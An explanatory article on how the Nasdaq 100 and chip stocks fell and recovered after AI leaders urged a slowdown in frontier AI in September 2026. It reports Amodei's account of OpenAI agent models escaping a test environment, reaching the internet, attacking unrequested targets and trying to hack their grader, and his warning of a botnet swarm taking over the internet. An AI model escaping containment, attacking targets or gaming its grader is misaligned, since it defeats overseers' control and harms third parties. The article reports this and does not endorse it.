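# The Nasdaq 100's fall and rebound after AI leaders' risk warnings in September 2026

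## What state were AI stocks in before the warnings?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run rival AI developers, quickly backed him. Shares of companies that supply chips and computing power for AI fell hard over the following Monday and Tuesday. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 1.5% over those two days, according to The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (2026). Buyers returned the next week, and the index passed the record it had set in early June.

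Chip shares had already fallen steeply that summer before Amodei's essay appeared. Investors also faced a war, high oil prices and a probable rise in interest rates. Anyone who ignores these conditions will probably overestimate the essay's effect.

### The Nasdaq 100 and the Nasdaq Composite

The Nasdaq is an American stock exchange, and two indexes carry its name. The Nasdaq 100 follows about 100 of the largest companies on the exchange, excluding financial companies such as banks and insurers. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all of the thousands of shares that trade there. In news reports, "the Nasdaq" usually means the Composite, which causes a lot of confusion because the two indexes stand at different levels and move by different amounts. On 29 July 2026, the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.1% and the Composite fell 1.74%. That day's close left the Nasdaq 100 11% below its June record and the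 Composite about 9% below its own, as Reuters reported in *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed holds rates unchanged* (2026).

Both indexes weight companies by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. An index's change for the day is the sum of each company's percentage change multiplied by its weight. If a company makes up 8% of the index and its shares drop 10%, the index loses 0.8% even if nothing else moves. The same drop in a company with a weight of 0.2% would lower the index by only 0.02%. Nasdaq trims the weights of the largest members of the Nasdaq 100, but they remain far heavier than the rest. The heaviest include Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, all of which, except perhaps Apple, are heavily involved in AI. Losses in these six companies can therefore pull the Nasdaq 100 down even when most of its other members rise.

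The narrower Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, follows large chip companies with US listings and swings much more widely than either Nasdaq index.

### Who pays whom in the AI build-out

AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI need enormous amounts of computing power to train their models and run them for customers, and they rent most of it. Hyperscalers, the giant technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, build data centres on a vast scale, partly for their own AI and partly to rent out. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. They buy chips, often with borrowed money, and sell time on them.

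The spending on data centres goes to the companies that equip them. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them using machines from suppliers such as Lam Research and KLA. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Some of the spending also goes to firms less directly tied to AI, such as Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment, and Caterpillar, which sells generators.

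Subhani (2026), in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*, reported that the research firm TrendForce expected nine big cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, to put $886.7 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, about 90% more than in 2025. TrendForce also expected them to raise their capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets (here mostly data centres and chips), to about $1.3 trillion in 2027. The money these companies spend on chips is revenue for chipmakers, so a chipmaker's share price depends heavily on how much investors think a handful of customers will spend over the next few years. A call for slower AI development could therefore hurt equipment makers, because the labs and cloud companies would need fewer machines if they held back.

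The buyers used to pay for most of this out of profits, but by the summer of 2026 they were also borrowing heavily. Subhani put AI-related bonds and loans at roughly $450 billion to $490 billion, and the technology giants' off-balance-sheet debt and future lease commitments at about $1.65 trillion. If interest rates on the bonds and loans rose by one percentage point, borrowers would pay an extra $4.5 billion to $4.9 billion a year once they had refinanced all of them, which is small compared with $886.7 billion of spending. Higher borrowing costs mostly affect new projects and weaker borrowers, and the analysts Subhani cited said that lenders were demanding a higher return with each new data centre.

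Interest rates also affect share prices in a second way, which doesn't involve borrowing. Investors value a share by the profits they expect from it, and they discount distant profits because they could meanwhile earn interest on safe government bonds. At a discount rate of 4%, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth about $68 today, while at 5% it is worth about $61, or 9% less. Much of the profit investors expect from AI companies is years away, so a rise in long-term interest rates tends to hurt AI shares more than those of, say, a supermarket chain.

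### A record in June, a rout in July

AI stocks did very well in the first half of 2026. On 26 May the Nasdaq 100 closed above 30,000 for the first time, at 30,001.32. DPA International's *Nasdaq 100 tops 30,000 for first time on AI boom* (2026) credited renewed enthusiasm for AI and hopes of progress in talks to end the Iran war. US shares were still edging to new records on 2 June, led by the winners of the AI boom, according to ABC News' *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 set a record in the first days of June that stood until the second half of September.

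On 5 June, chip shares slid and strong jobs data made investors fear a rise in interest rates. Bargain hunters returned on Monday 8 June, helped by news that Iran and Israel had stopped attacking each other, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq rise as tech, chipmakers rebound* (2026). Chip shares kept climbing for another two weeks. The SOX chip index doubled between the start of the year and 22 June, according to Dong Jing's (董) *从ICU到KTV* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

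The Nasdaq 100 did not set a new record in those two weeks, even though chip shares performed so well. One likely reason is that the index is heavily weighted towards the companies that buy the chips. On 17 June, after a US central bank meeting, shares in all of the "Magnificent Seven" (the six companies named above plus Tesla) fell by at least 1%.

The SOX fell 29% from 22 June to 29 July, but because it had doubled earlier in the year, it was still 42% above its January level. The decline was uneven. wallstreetONLINE's *Starkes Börsenhalbjahr mit Nasdaq-Rally* (2026) described strong gains in the Nasdaq indexes on the last two days of June, as investors bought after the first dip.

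July's selling had several causes. Investors worried that the big companies were spending billions on AI at the expense of free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its running costs and capital spending. They also disliked the growing number of AI-linked investments among the same few firms. Chinese competitors were releasing cheaper AI models and better chips. When the Chinese memory maker ChangXin listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July, they rose nearly 500% on the first day, and investors sold SK Hynix and Micron for fear of a new rival. Subhani called this a bit of an overreaction, since memory chips were scarce worldwide and ChangXin did not yet make high-bandwidth memory on a commercial scale. That seems right, but in the last week of July large institutions, including hedge funds that had led the rally, were selling technology shares at an unprecedented pace.

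The worst day was Wednesday 29 July. SK Hynix reported that its quarterly profit had risen sixfold, but its shares fell 10% because investors had hoped for more. Vertiv missed its revenue forecasts and lost 17%. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen tiefer, Fed-Erkenntnisse belasten* (2026) reported that Micron fell 10% and Nvidia 3.6%. Caterpillar lost almost 7% after an analyst pointed to growing state and local restrictions on building data centres. The Composite fell for the sixth day in a row. That evening Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $125 billion to $130 billion, leaving the top at $145 billion. Its shares dropped 4% in late trading.

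Investors often call a fall of 10% from a peak a "correction". The Nasdaq 100 had clearly suffered one by 29 July. The Composite was a borderline case, since Reuters put its fall at about 9% and Subhani put it at 10%. The difference probably comes from rounding or from measuring against a peak within the trading day.

The Nasdaq 100 fell 11% from its June record to a summer low of around 27,000 points. This estimate takes the record as just over 30,000, since it was above the 30,001 of late May.

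### A recovery that stalled

The Nasdaq 100 turned upward quickly, gaining almost 3% on 30 July. *NASDAQ 100 steigt dank eines einzigen Ergebnisberichts* (2026) credits a single company's results in its headline, and reports that the index was still about 9% below its June high. Amazon and Microsoft both rallied on strong results, and both argued that their data centres would earn money for decades. Microsoft extended the useful life it assumes for its data centres from 15 to 25 years. The chips inside wear out or go out of date much sooner, so this only partly addresses the worry about returns.

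According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, the SOX jumped 6.6% and the Composite 2.6% on 4 August, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, closed above 7,700 for the first time. The broad market was back at a record within a week of the July low, but the Nasdaq 100 was still below its peak, and chip shares were even further below theirs. Even after the late September rally, the SOX was 13% below its June peak.

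Investors had also become pickier. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, reported better second-quarter results than forecast on 4 August, but its shares fell because it had spent more than $18 billion on capital projects in the quarter. Heavy capital spending also hurt Meta's shares for much of the year. Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley told clients that "the market is no longer rewarding AI investment on faith alone," though he expected the AI build-out to survive.

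The technology indexes showed little net change after early August. The Nasdaq Composite was lower on 11 September than on 4 August.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq 100 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, close | 30,001.32 | |
| June record | above 30,001 | about 26,900 (estimate) |
| 29 July, close | about 27,000 (estimate) | 24,442.94 |
| 4 August, close | | about 26,600 (estimate) |
| 11 September, close | 29,368.44 | 26,333.04 |

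The estimates for the Composite work back from percentage changes in the reports by Reuters, Briefing.com and ABC News.

News about AI had caused sudden sell-offs before. In early 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led investors to rush to sell chip shares, and Nvidia lost 17% in one day. Earlier in 2026, new tools from Anthropic led to heavy selling of shares in companies that AI might replace, from software makers to asset managers. Dong noted that both scares later looked exaggerated.

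### Oil, inflation and the Federal Reserve

AI shares also faced pressures from outside the industry. The war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf and a main route for the world's oil. Higher oil prices make fuel more expensive, and then many other things. US inflation had already been above the target of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for more than five years. When inflation stays high, the Federal Reserve tends to raise its interest rate, which makes borrowing more expensive, including for companies building data centres.

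The Federal Reserve had moved closer to raising interest rates over the summer. On 17 June, at the first meeting under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, it kept its rate between 3.5% and 3.75%, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink after hawkish signals from Fed* (2026) reported that nine of 18 officials now expected an increase before the end of the year, up from none in the previous forecasts. On 29 July the Fed held the rate again, though three of the 12 voting members wanted an immediate rise of a quarter of a percentage point. New Iranian attacks sent oil prices up sharply the same day, so oil and interest rates also contributed to the July low in technology shares.

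Long-term rates were high too. The yield on the 10-year Treasury note was 4.69% on 3 August, even after falling from its highest levels of the year, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*. This yield is what the US government pays to borrow for ten years, and it is the benchmark for most company debt.

In the second week of September, oil prices rose again and shares fell. The S&P 500 dropped four days running, its longest losing streak since June. The pressure eased somewhat on Friday 11 September, as Iran and the Gulf states planned to discuss the Strait of Hormuz after the weekend and Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell by nearly 3%. That day's inflation report showed prices rising at 3.4% a year (Nieuws.nl, *Wall Street sluit hoger na inflatie en dalende olieprijzen*, 2026), the same pace as before and close to what economists had forecast.

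The Nasdaq 100 rose 0.91% that Friday to close at 29,368.44, and nearly all of the Magnificent Seven gained, according to onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). The index was still at least 2% below its June record. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1%, which brought its gain for the year to 13.3%, but it ended the week down 0.7%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026).

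Cheaper oil seems to have been the main reason shares rose on Friday, since the news on interest rates was, if anything, bad for them. Bond traders became more confident that the Federal Reserve, which was due to meet the following week, would soon raise its rate.

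## What did the AI leaders say on the weekend of 12 September 2026?

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his own website on Saturday 12 September, so US investors could not trade on it until Monday 14 September. He told AI companies, including his own, to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building frontier models, the most capable of their time, but would take long enough over each to make it safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

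### The three-step plan

Amodei first proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as the AI tester METR, much the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic could take this step alone and committed to it at once, and he called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

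He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is presumably why he added that some of this coordination would need government support. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. Amodei said the steps need not come strictly in this order and that some might be much harder than others.

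He did not mention chips, data centres or capital spending in any of the steps he listed. The closest he came to saying how long the delay would last was "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Investors in chipmakers therefore had to work out for themselves how pacing would affect orders. A slower pace would probably reduce the labs' demand for computing power much more for training new models than for running existing ones.

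### Why Amodei wanted to slow down now

One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that, if left unchecked, this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

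The other was a hacking incident at OpenAI. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that during a test, OpenAI's models broke out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks without constant supervision. Amodei said a swarm of them attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

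His starkest warning followed from this incident. He was personally worried that in six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm about as badly behaved as the one at OpenAI but considerably more capable could take over the entire internet. It would do so with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the figure to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. This warning concerns economic damage, which falls far short of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

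*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Amodei's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25% and Musk's at 10% to 20%. Neither estimate was new that weekend.

Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that a delay would now be useful because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) succeeds and fails.

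### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said he would commit OpenAI to similar outside oversight and would have more to share soon. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools. Of the three men, Altman came closest to accepting a specific part of the plan, but he only promised details later, which is weaker than Anthropic's commitment.

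Musk, the founder of the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" on his social network X. He repeated his view that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is a bigger risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. These statements strongly supported Amodei's assessment but did not commit xAI to evaluators or a slower pace.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was more reserved. He said that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported early on Sunday. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July he had proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is the private organisation that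 polices American stockbrokers. The two plans could work together, but Hassabis would let one central body hold back a model, while Amodei would begin with inspectors inside each company.

The four men agreed that AI companies should develop AI more slowly, or at least more carefully. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not say in these replies how much companies should slow down or when they should start. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares, so anyone who wanted to sell on the news had to sell something else, such as shares in the two companies' suppliers.

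### Altman's interview and the delayed share listing

Altman had already said something similar before the essay came out, in an interview with Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, on Friday 11 September. The magazine published it on Saturday. He told her that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He also alluded to a pact with other AI companies to slow down until safety work could catch up with the models' capabilities. This was arguably bigger news for chip investors than "I agree with Dario", because OpenAI is one of the largest users of computing power and Altman was describing an agreement already in the making.

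He also ruled out holding OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, before 2027. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that he said "not 2026" when asked about the timing, and explained that OpenAI had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wrote that markets were not the reason for the delay.

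Business Today's *OpenAI may delay IPO to 2027* (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because Altman would not compromise on a valuation of as much as $1 trillion. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* added that advisers recommended waiting because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX had performed poorly since its own listing. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, fell 13% on the news. Safety may well have become a real reason for the delay by September, but investors had known for more than two months that the listing would probably slip, and Altman's confirmation removed the remaining doubt.

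### The warnings that came before

Amodei's call carried more weight because it followed a summer of similar statements:

- **Early June:** Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work.
- **July:** 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Late that month, Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.
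- **August:** The US government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. Altman admitted to "some missteps as a company" and said OpenAI was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).
- **Tuesday 8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
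- **The same week:** OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

The July letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down in case the world needed them, whereas Amodei wrote in his September essay that companies must slow down now.

All of this was public by the close of trading on Friday 11 September, and the Nasdaq 100 rose that day. Over the weekend, the head of a leading lab gave a detailed plan, his main competitors publicly agreed, and Altman hinted at a pact. Anthropic's June statement had gone at least as far in principle, so the agreement among competitors was probably the most important new development.

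### Trump's reply and the argument about China

President Donald Trump responded on Sunday from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, telling reporters that "negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails", but ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) noted that he gave no specifics.

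Trump was blunter on Monday, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. In a second post, he said regulation could drive the AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz, *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*, 2026). He also claimed that the industry was already regulated (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026), although the federal review of new models was voluntary and its terms were unclear.

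Scribner (2026) counted this as Trump's third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. The article, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, appeared at 10:13 a.m. in New York on Monday, 43 minutes after share trading opened, so investors knew early in the session that the White House did not intend to force a slowdown.

Other politicians were more open to rules. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. He also warned against losing America's edge over China and said "we don't need everybody to panic right now." Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, expected officials to meet that week to discuss the next steps. With congressional elections less than two months away, voters were complaining too, mostly about data centres.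 In a Gallup poll in March, nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area.

Trump and Amodei both wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, but they disagreed about whether it could slow down and stay ahead. Amodei wrote that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he argued that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the lead. If only democratic countries slowed down, China would presumably catch up somewhat, so his plan depends on how large the lead is and whether China would accept limits that others could verify. Trump would soon have a chance to raise the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was due to visit him later that month.

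In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned the premise that the two men shared. Bauschard accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in the best models does not automatically become military dominance, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else also count. Bauschard also questioned the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. This is a fair challenge to Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's case for slowing down, which rests largely on the same fear of losing control.

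### What had not happened

When trading began on Monday, no lab had halted training in response to the essay, and no law had changed. Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators in, OpenAI had promised something similar, and Altman had only hinted at a pact. Amodei said the companies would need government support for some of the coordination that could slow the whole industry, and the president was against it. US legislation on AI was still largely stalled on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

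## How far did the Nasdaq 100 fall?

The Nasdaq 100 closed 0.82% lower on Monday 14 September and lost another 0.65% on Tuesday, according to onvista and Börse Online. Over the two days it lost about 430 points, or 1.5%. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 1.3%.

| Close in September 2026 | Nasdaq 100 | Change | Nasdaq Composite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 | about 29,104 (estimate) | | about 26,070 (estimate) | |
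| Friday 11 | 29,368.44 | +0.91% | 26,333.04 | +1.0% |
| Monday 14 | 29,127.16 | −0.82% | 26,186.41 | −0.56% |
| Tuesday 15 | 28,938 | −0.65% | 25,981.57 | −0.78% |
| Monday and Tuesday together | | −1.5% | | −1.3% |

The estimates for Thursday work back from Friday's closes and percentage gains.

### Monday 14 September

Asian investors could react first because trading in Seoul opens on Sunday evening New York time. Onvista's *KI-Sorgen belasten Wall Street* (2026) reported that South Korea's technology-heavy Kospi index slumped and that European investors then avoided technology shares too. The selling had been going on for hours when New York opened at 9:30 a.m.

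At 10 a.m. the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.24% at 29,004, with chip shares falling the most. The S&P 500 was down 0.52%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies from many industries, was down 0.25%. If investors had mainly been worried about the economy as a whole, the three indexes would probably have fallen by more similar amounts.

By midday the indexes had recovered some of their early losses, according to *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer* (2026), a Dow Jones news agency report. The Dow traded above Friday's close for a while. *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) described a "significant recovery attempt" during the day.

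The Nasdaq 100 closed at 29,127.16, after recovering about a third of the points it had lost by 10 a.m. The S&P 500 closed down 0.48% and the Dow down 0.29%, both roughly where they had been at 10 a.m. The recovery after that hour was therefore mostly in technology shares.

onvista attributed the rebound to a moderate easing in oil prices rather than to President Trump's rejection of new AI guardrails, which was in the news by 10:13 a.m. Brent crude still settled 1% higher at $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut an important pipeline, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so the easing must have been a retreat from higher prices earlier in the day.

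Eight of the S&P 500's 11 sectors fell. Technology fell the most, by 1.67%, while communication services gained 2.79%. That sector includes Alphabet and Meta, two of the most heavily weighted companies in the Nasdaq 100, which helps explain why that index lost about half as much as the technology sector.

### Tuesday 15 September

Half an hour after Tuesday's opening, the Nasdaq 100 stood at 29,126, almost exactly its Monday close, while the Dow was already down 0.65%, according to onvista's *Wall Street sinkt erneut* (2026). Nearly all of the Nasdaq 100's loss that day came after 10 a.m.

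Chip shares, which had dragged the index down on Monday, partly recovered. Börse Online listed Qualcomm, AMD and Marvell among the day's best performers in the Nasdaq 100, with gains of 1.3% to 4.3%, and Nvidia rose 0.6%. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, told clients he saw "no signs of slowing in customer orders" for chips and raised his estimate of the chip market in 2030 from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

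The index fell anyway because the shares of other large members fell. Consumer discretionary, which covers things people can put off buying and includes Amazon and Tesla, lost 1.76%, the most of any S&P 500 sector. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026) reported that Brent crude rose 2.9% to $108.75 and the 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.04%, its highest since 2007. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate the next day.

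The two days' sell-offs therefore look different. On Monday investors sold chip shares in particular, and on Tuesday they sold nearly everything except energy companies and some of those same chip shares. The index did fall 1.5% after the warnings, but that figure includes the second day, when the shares most exposed to a slowdown in AI were recovering.

### Was it a six-week low?

The Express Tribune's *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Nasdaq 100 "slid 1.2% to a six-week low in early trading". This low was intraday, meaning the index reached it during the session.

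The Nasdaq 100 closed at about 29,104 on Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei published his essay. It closed 23 points higher on Monday, so Monday's close was not a six-week low. Neither was the Composite's, which was more than 100 points above Thursday's.

Tuesday's close of 28,938 was the Nasdaq 100's lowest since early August, assuming Reuters was right that the index hit a six-week low on Monday morning. The index was then down 1.2% from Friday's close, at about 29,016, so every close in the previous six weeks must have been higher. Tuesday's close was also the lowest of the whole episode, since the index ended Wednesday with a tiny gain (onvista, *Aktien New York*, 2026).

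"Six-week low" makes Monday's fall sound larger than it was, because the index was already close to such a low before the weekend. Friedrich (2026) reported in *Viertes Minus in Folge für Dow, S&P und Nasdaq* that the Nasdaq fell for a fourth straight day on 10 September as oil prices climbed. By 10 a.m. on Monday, the Nasdaq 100 had lost all of Friday's gain and was about 0.3% below Thursday's close. Without Friday's rally, a fall of about 0.3% would have taken the index to the same low.

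The Dow fell even less relative to the week before. During trading on Thursday 10 September it dropped to just under 52,000, its lowest level since the end of July, onvista reported. It closed above that level on both Monday and Tuesday.

At 28,938, the Nasdaq 100 was about 3.5% below its close of 26 May, the first above 30,000, and slightly further below its June record. It was still about 7% above its low in the summer chip slump.

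### Why headlines gave different sizes for the same fall

A reader following the news could have seen at least four figures for the fall, all of them correct:

- **0.56%:** the Nasdaq Composite at Monday's close.
- **0.82%:** the Nasdaq 100 at Monday's close.
- **1.2%:** the Nasdaq 100 early on Monday.
- **1.5%:** the Nasdaq 100 over Monday and Tuesday.

Much of the confusion came from the similar names of two indexes, the Nasdaq 100 and the Nasdaq Composite. On Monday evening, onvista and trend.at published nearly identical agency reports, the latter titled *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). Both attributed the fall to the debate over AI safety, but onvista reported the Nasdaq 100's 0.82% loss and trend.at reported the Composite's 0.56% loss. The trend.at report still called its index an "Auswahlindex" (an index of selected shares), which describes the Nasdaq 100 but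 not the Composite. An editor had presumably changed the name and numbers but not the rest of the sentence.

News outlets again reported different indexes on Tuesday, but this time the Composite fell further than the Nasdaq 100. Börse Online gave the Nasdaq 100's loss as 0.65%, while trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen tiefer, hohe Ölpreise belasten vor Fed* (2026) gave the Composite's as 0.78%. The Nasdaq 100's daily loss had therefore shrunk from the 0.82% onvista reported on Monday, while the Composite's had grown from the 0.56% trend.at reported. A reader who compared onvista's Monday figure with trend.at's Tuesday figure would have mixed the two indexes and thought that the selling had barely slowed.

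Timing caused the other large difference. Reuters reported a 1.2% fall while New York was still trading, which was a fair figure at that moment. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, published the story online about nine hours after the New York close. It still gave only the early figure, although the index had ended the day down 0.82%. News agencies supply papers all over the world, so an early figure can keep appearing long after the market has changed.

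### How $600 billion can be 1.5%

The most dramatic figure was in dollars. The Business Times reported that the Nasdaq 100's two-day fall erased more than $600 billion in market value. Dividing the loss in dollars by the loss in per cent gives the value of the whole index:

$600 billion ÷ 0.015 = $40 trillion

The companies in the index were together worth about $40 trillion, so every 1% move added or removed about $400 billion. Monday's fall erased roughly $335 billion and Tuesday's roughly $265 billion. Friday's rally, which attracted far less attention, had added about $365 billion. The percentage change is more useful to an ordinary investor. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index lost about $147 over the two days.

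The $40 trillion figure is rough because the index reduces the weights of the largest companies, while a dollar total counts their full value. If those companies did better than the rest, the index would have fallen by a larger percentage than the combined market value, and the true total would be somewhat above $40 trillion. Monday's gain in communication services suggests that at least some of them did.

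The $600 billion "erased" in those two days was a drop in the market value of investors' shares, not money that left the stock market. Market value counts every share at the latest price, though only a small fraction of a company's shares change hands on any one day. If a few sellers accept a price 1% lower, the company's market value drops by 1%, and shareholders who didn't trade also see their holdings lose 1%. A rise in prices could restore the lost value just as quickly.

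### How it compares with earlier AI shocks

The sell-off over DeepSeek's cheap model was much bigger. On Monday 27 January 2025 the Nasdaq 100 and the Composite each lost about 3%. In September 2026 the Nasdaq 100 fell half as much over two days, and less than a third as much on the Monday. Nvidia lost 17% in the DeepSeek sell-off, or almost $600 billion of market value, which is about as much as all the Nasdaq 100 companies together lost over the two days in September 2026.

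The comparison in dollars understates the difference because the Nasdaq 100 was about a third higher in September 2026 than just before the DeepSeek sell-off. A 3% fall from that higher level would have cost about $1.2 trillion.

Both times, investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips than expected. But DeepSeek's model already existed and anyone could try it, while Amodei had only made a proposal that needed the cooperation of rivals and governments. That plausibly explains why investors reacted less strongly to the proposal, though the difference in the size of the falls does not prove it.

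The sell-off in early 2026 is a closer match in size. On 3 February, after Anthropic had released tools that automate legal and other office work, the Nasdaq 100 lost roughly 1.5%, about as much as it lost over two days in September. The Composite fell about 1.4% that day and Nvidia almost 3%. The Composite's losses reached about 4.5% by the end of 5 February, though disappointing news from individual companies, including the chipmaker AMD, contributed to the later part of that fall. In February, investors mainly sold shares in software and data companies, fearing that AI would become good enough to replace their products, whereas in September they sold shares in AI suppliers because AI might improve more slowly.

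Monday's 0.82% fall was not large by the standards of that summer. On 29 July, the worst day of the chip slump, the Nasdaq 100 lost 2.1%, and it gained almost 3% the next day.

The index understates the losses of the companies that supply the AI build-out. CoreWeave and Lam Research each fell more than 9% over the two days, about six times as much as the Nasdaq 100, according to The Business Times. Those losses were similar in size to Micron's 10% fall on July's worst day, but they barely affected the index because its largest members have much more weight.

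## Which stocks fell most, and why did some rise?

On Monday 14 September, investors sold shares in the companies that equip AI data centres and bought shares in software makers and several of the companies that pay for those data centres. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reported that more S&P 500 companies rose than fell that day, even though the index lost 0.5%.

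The table gives closing moves. Most of the Monday figures come from Choe and from *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. Sandisk's comes from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the two Korean companies' come from Lee's *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026). The two-day losses for Lam Research and CoreWeave come from The Business Times.

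| Business | Company | Monday 14 September | Monday and Tuesday together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.8% |
| | AMD | −4.4% | |
| | Broadcom | −4.8% | |
| Memory | Samsung (Seoul) | −4.1% | |
| | Sandisk | about −5% | |
| | Micron | −5.3% | |
| | SK Hynix (Seoul) | −6.4% | |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (US listing) | −7.3% | |
| | Lam Research | | down more than 9% |
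| Neoclouds | CoreWeave | | down more than 9% |
| AI developers and their investors | SpaceX | −2% | |
| | SoftBank (Tokyo) | −10.7% | |
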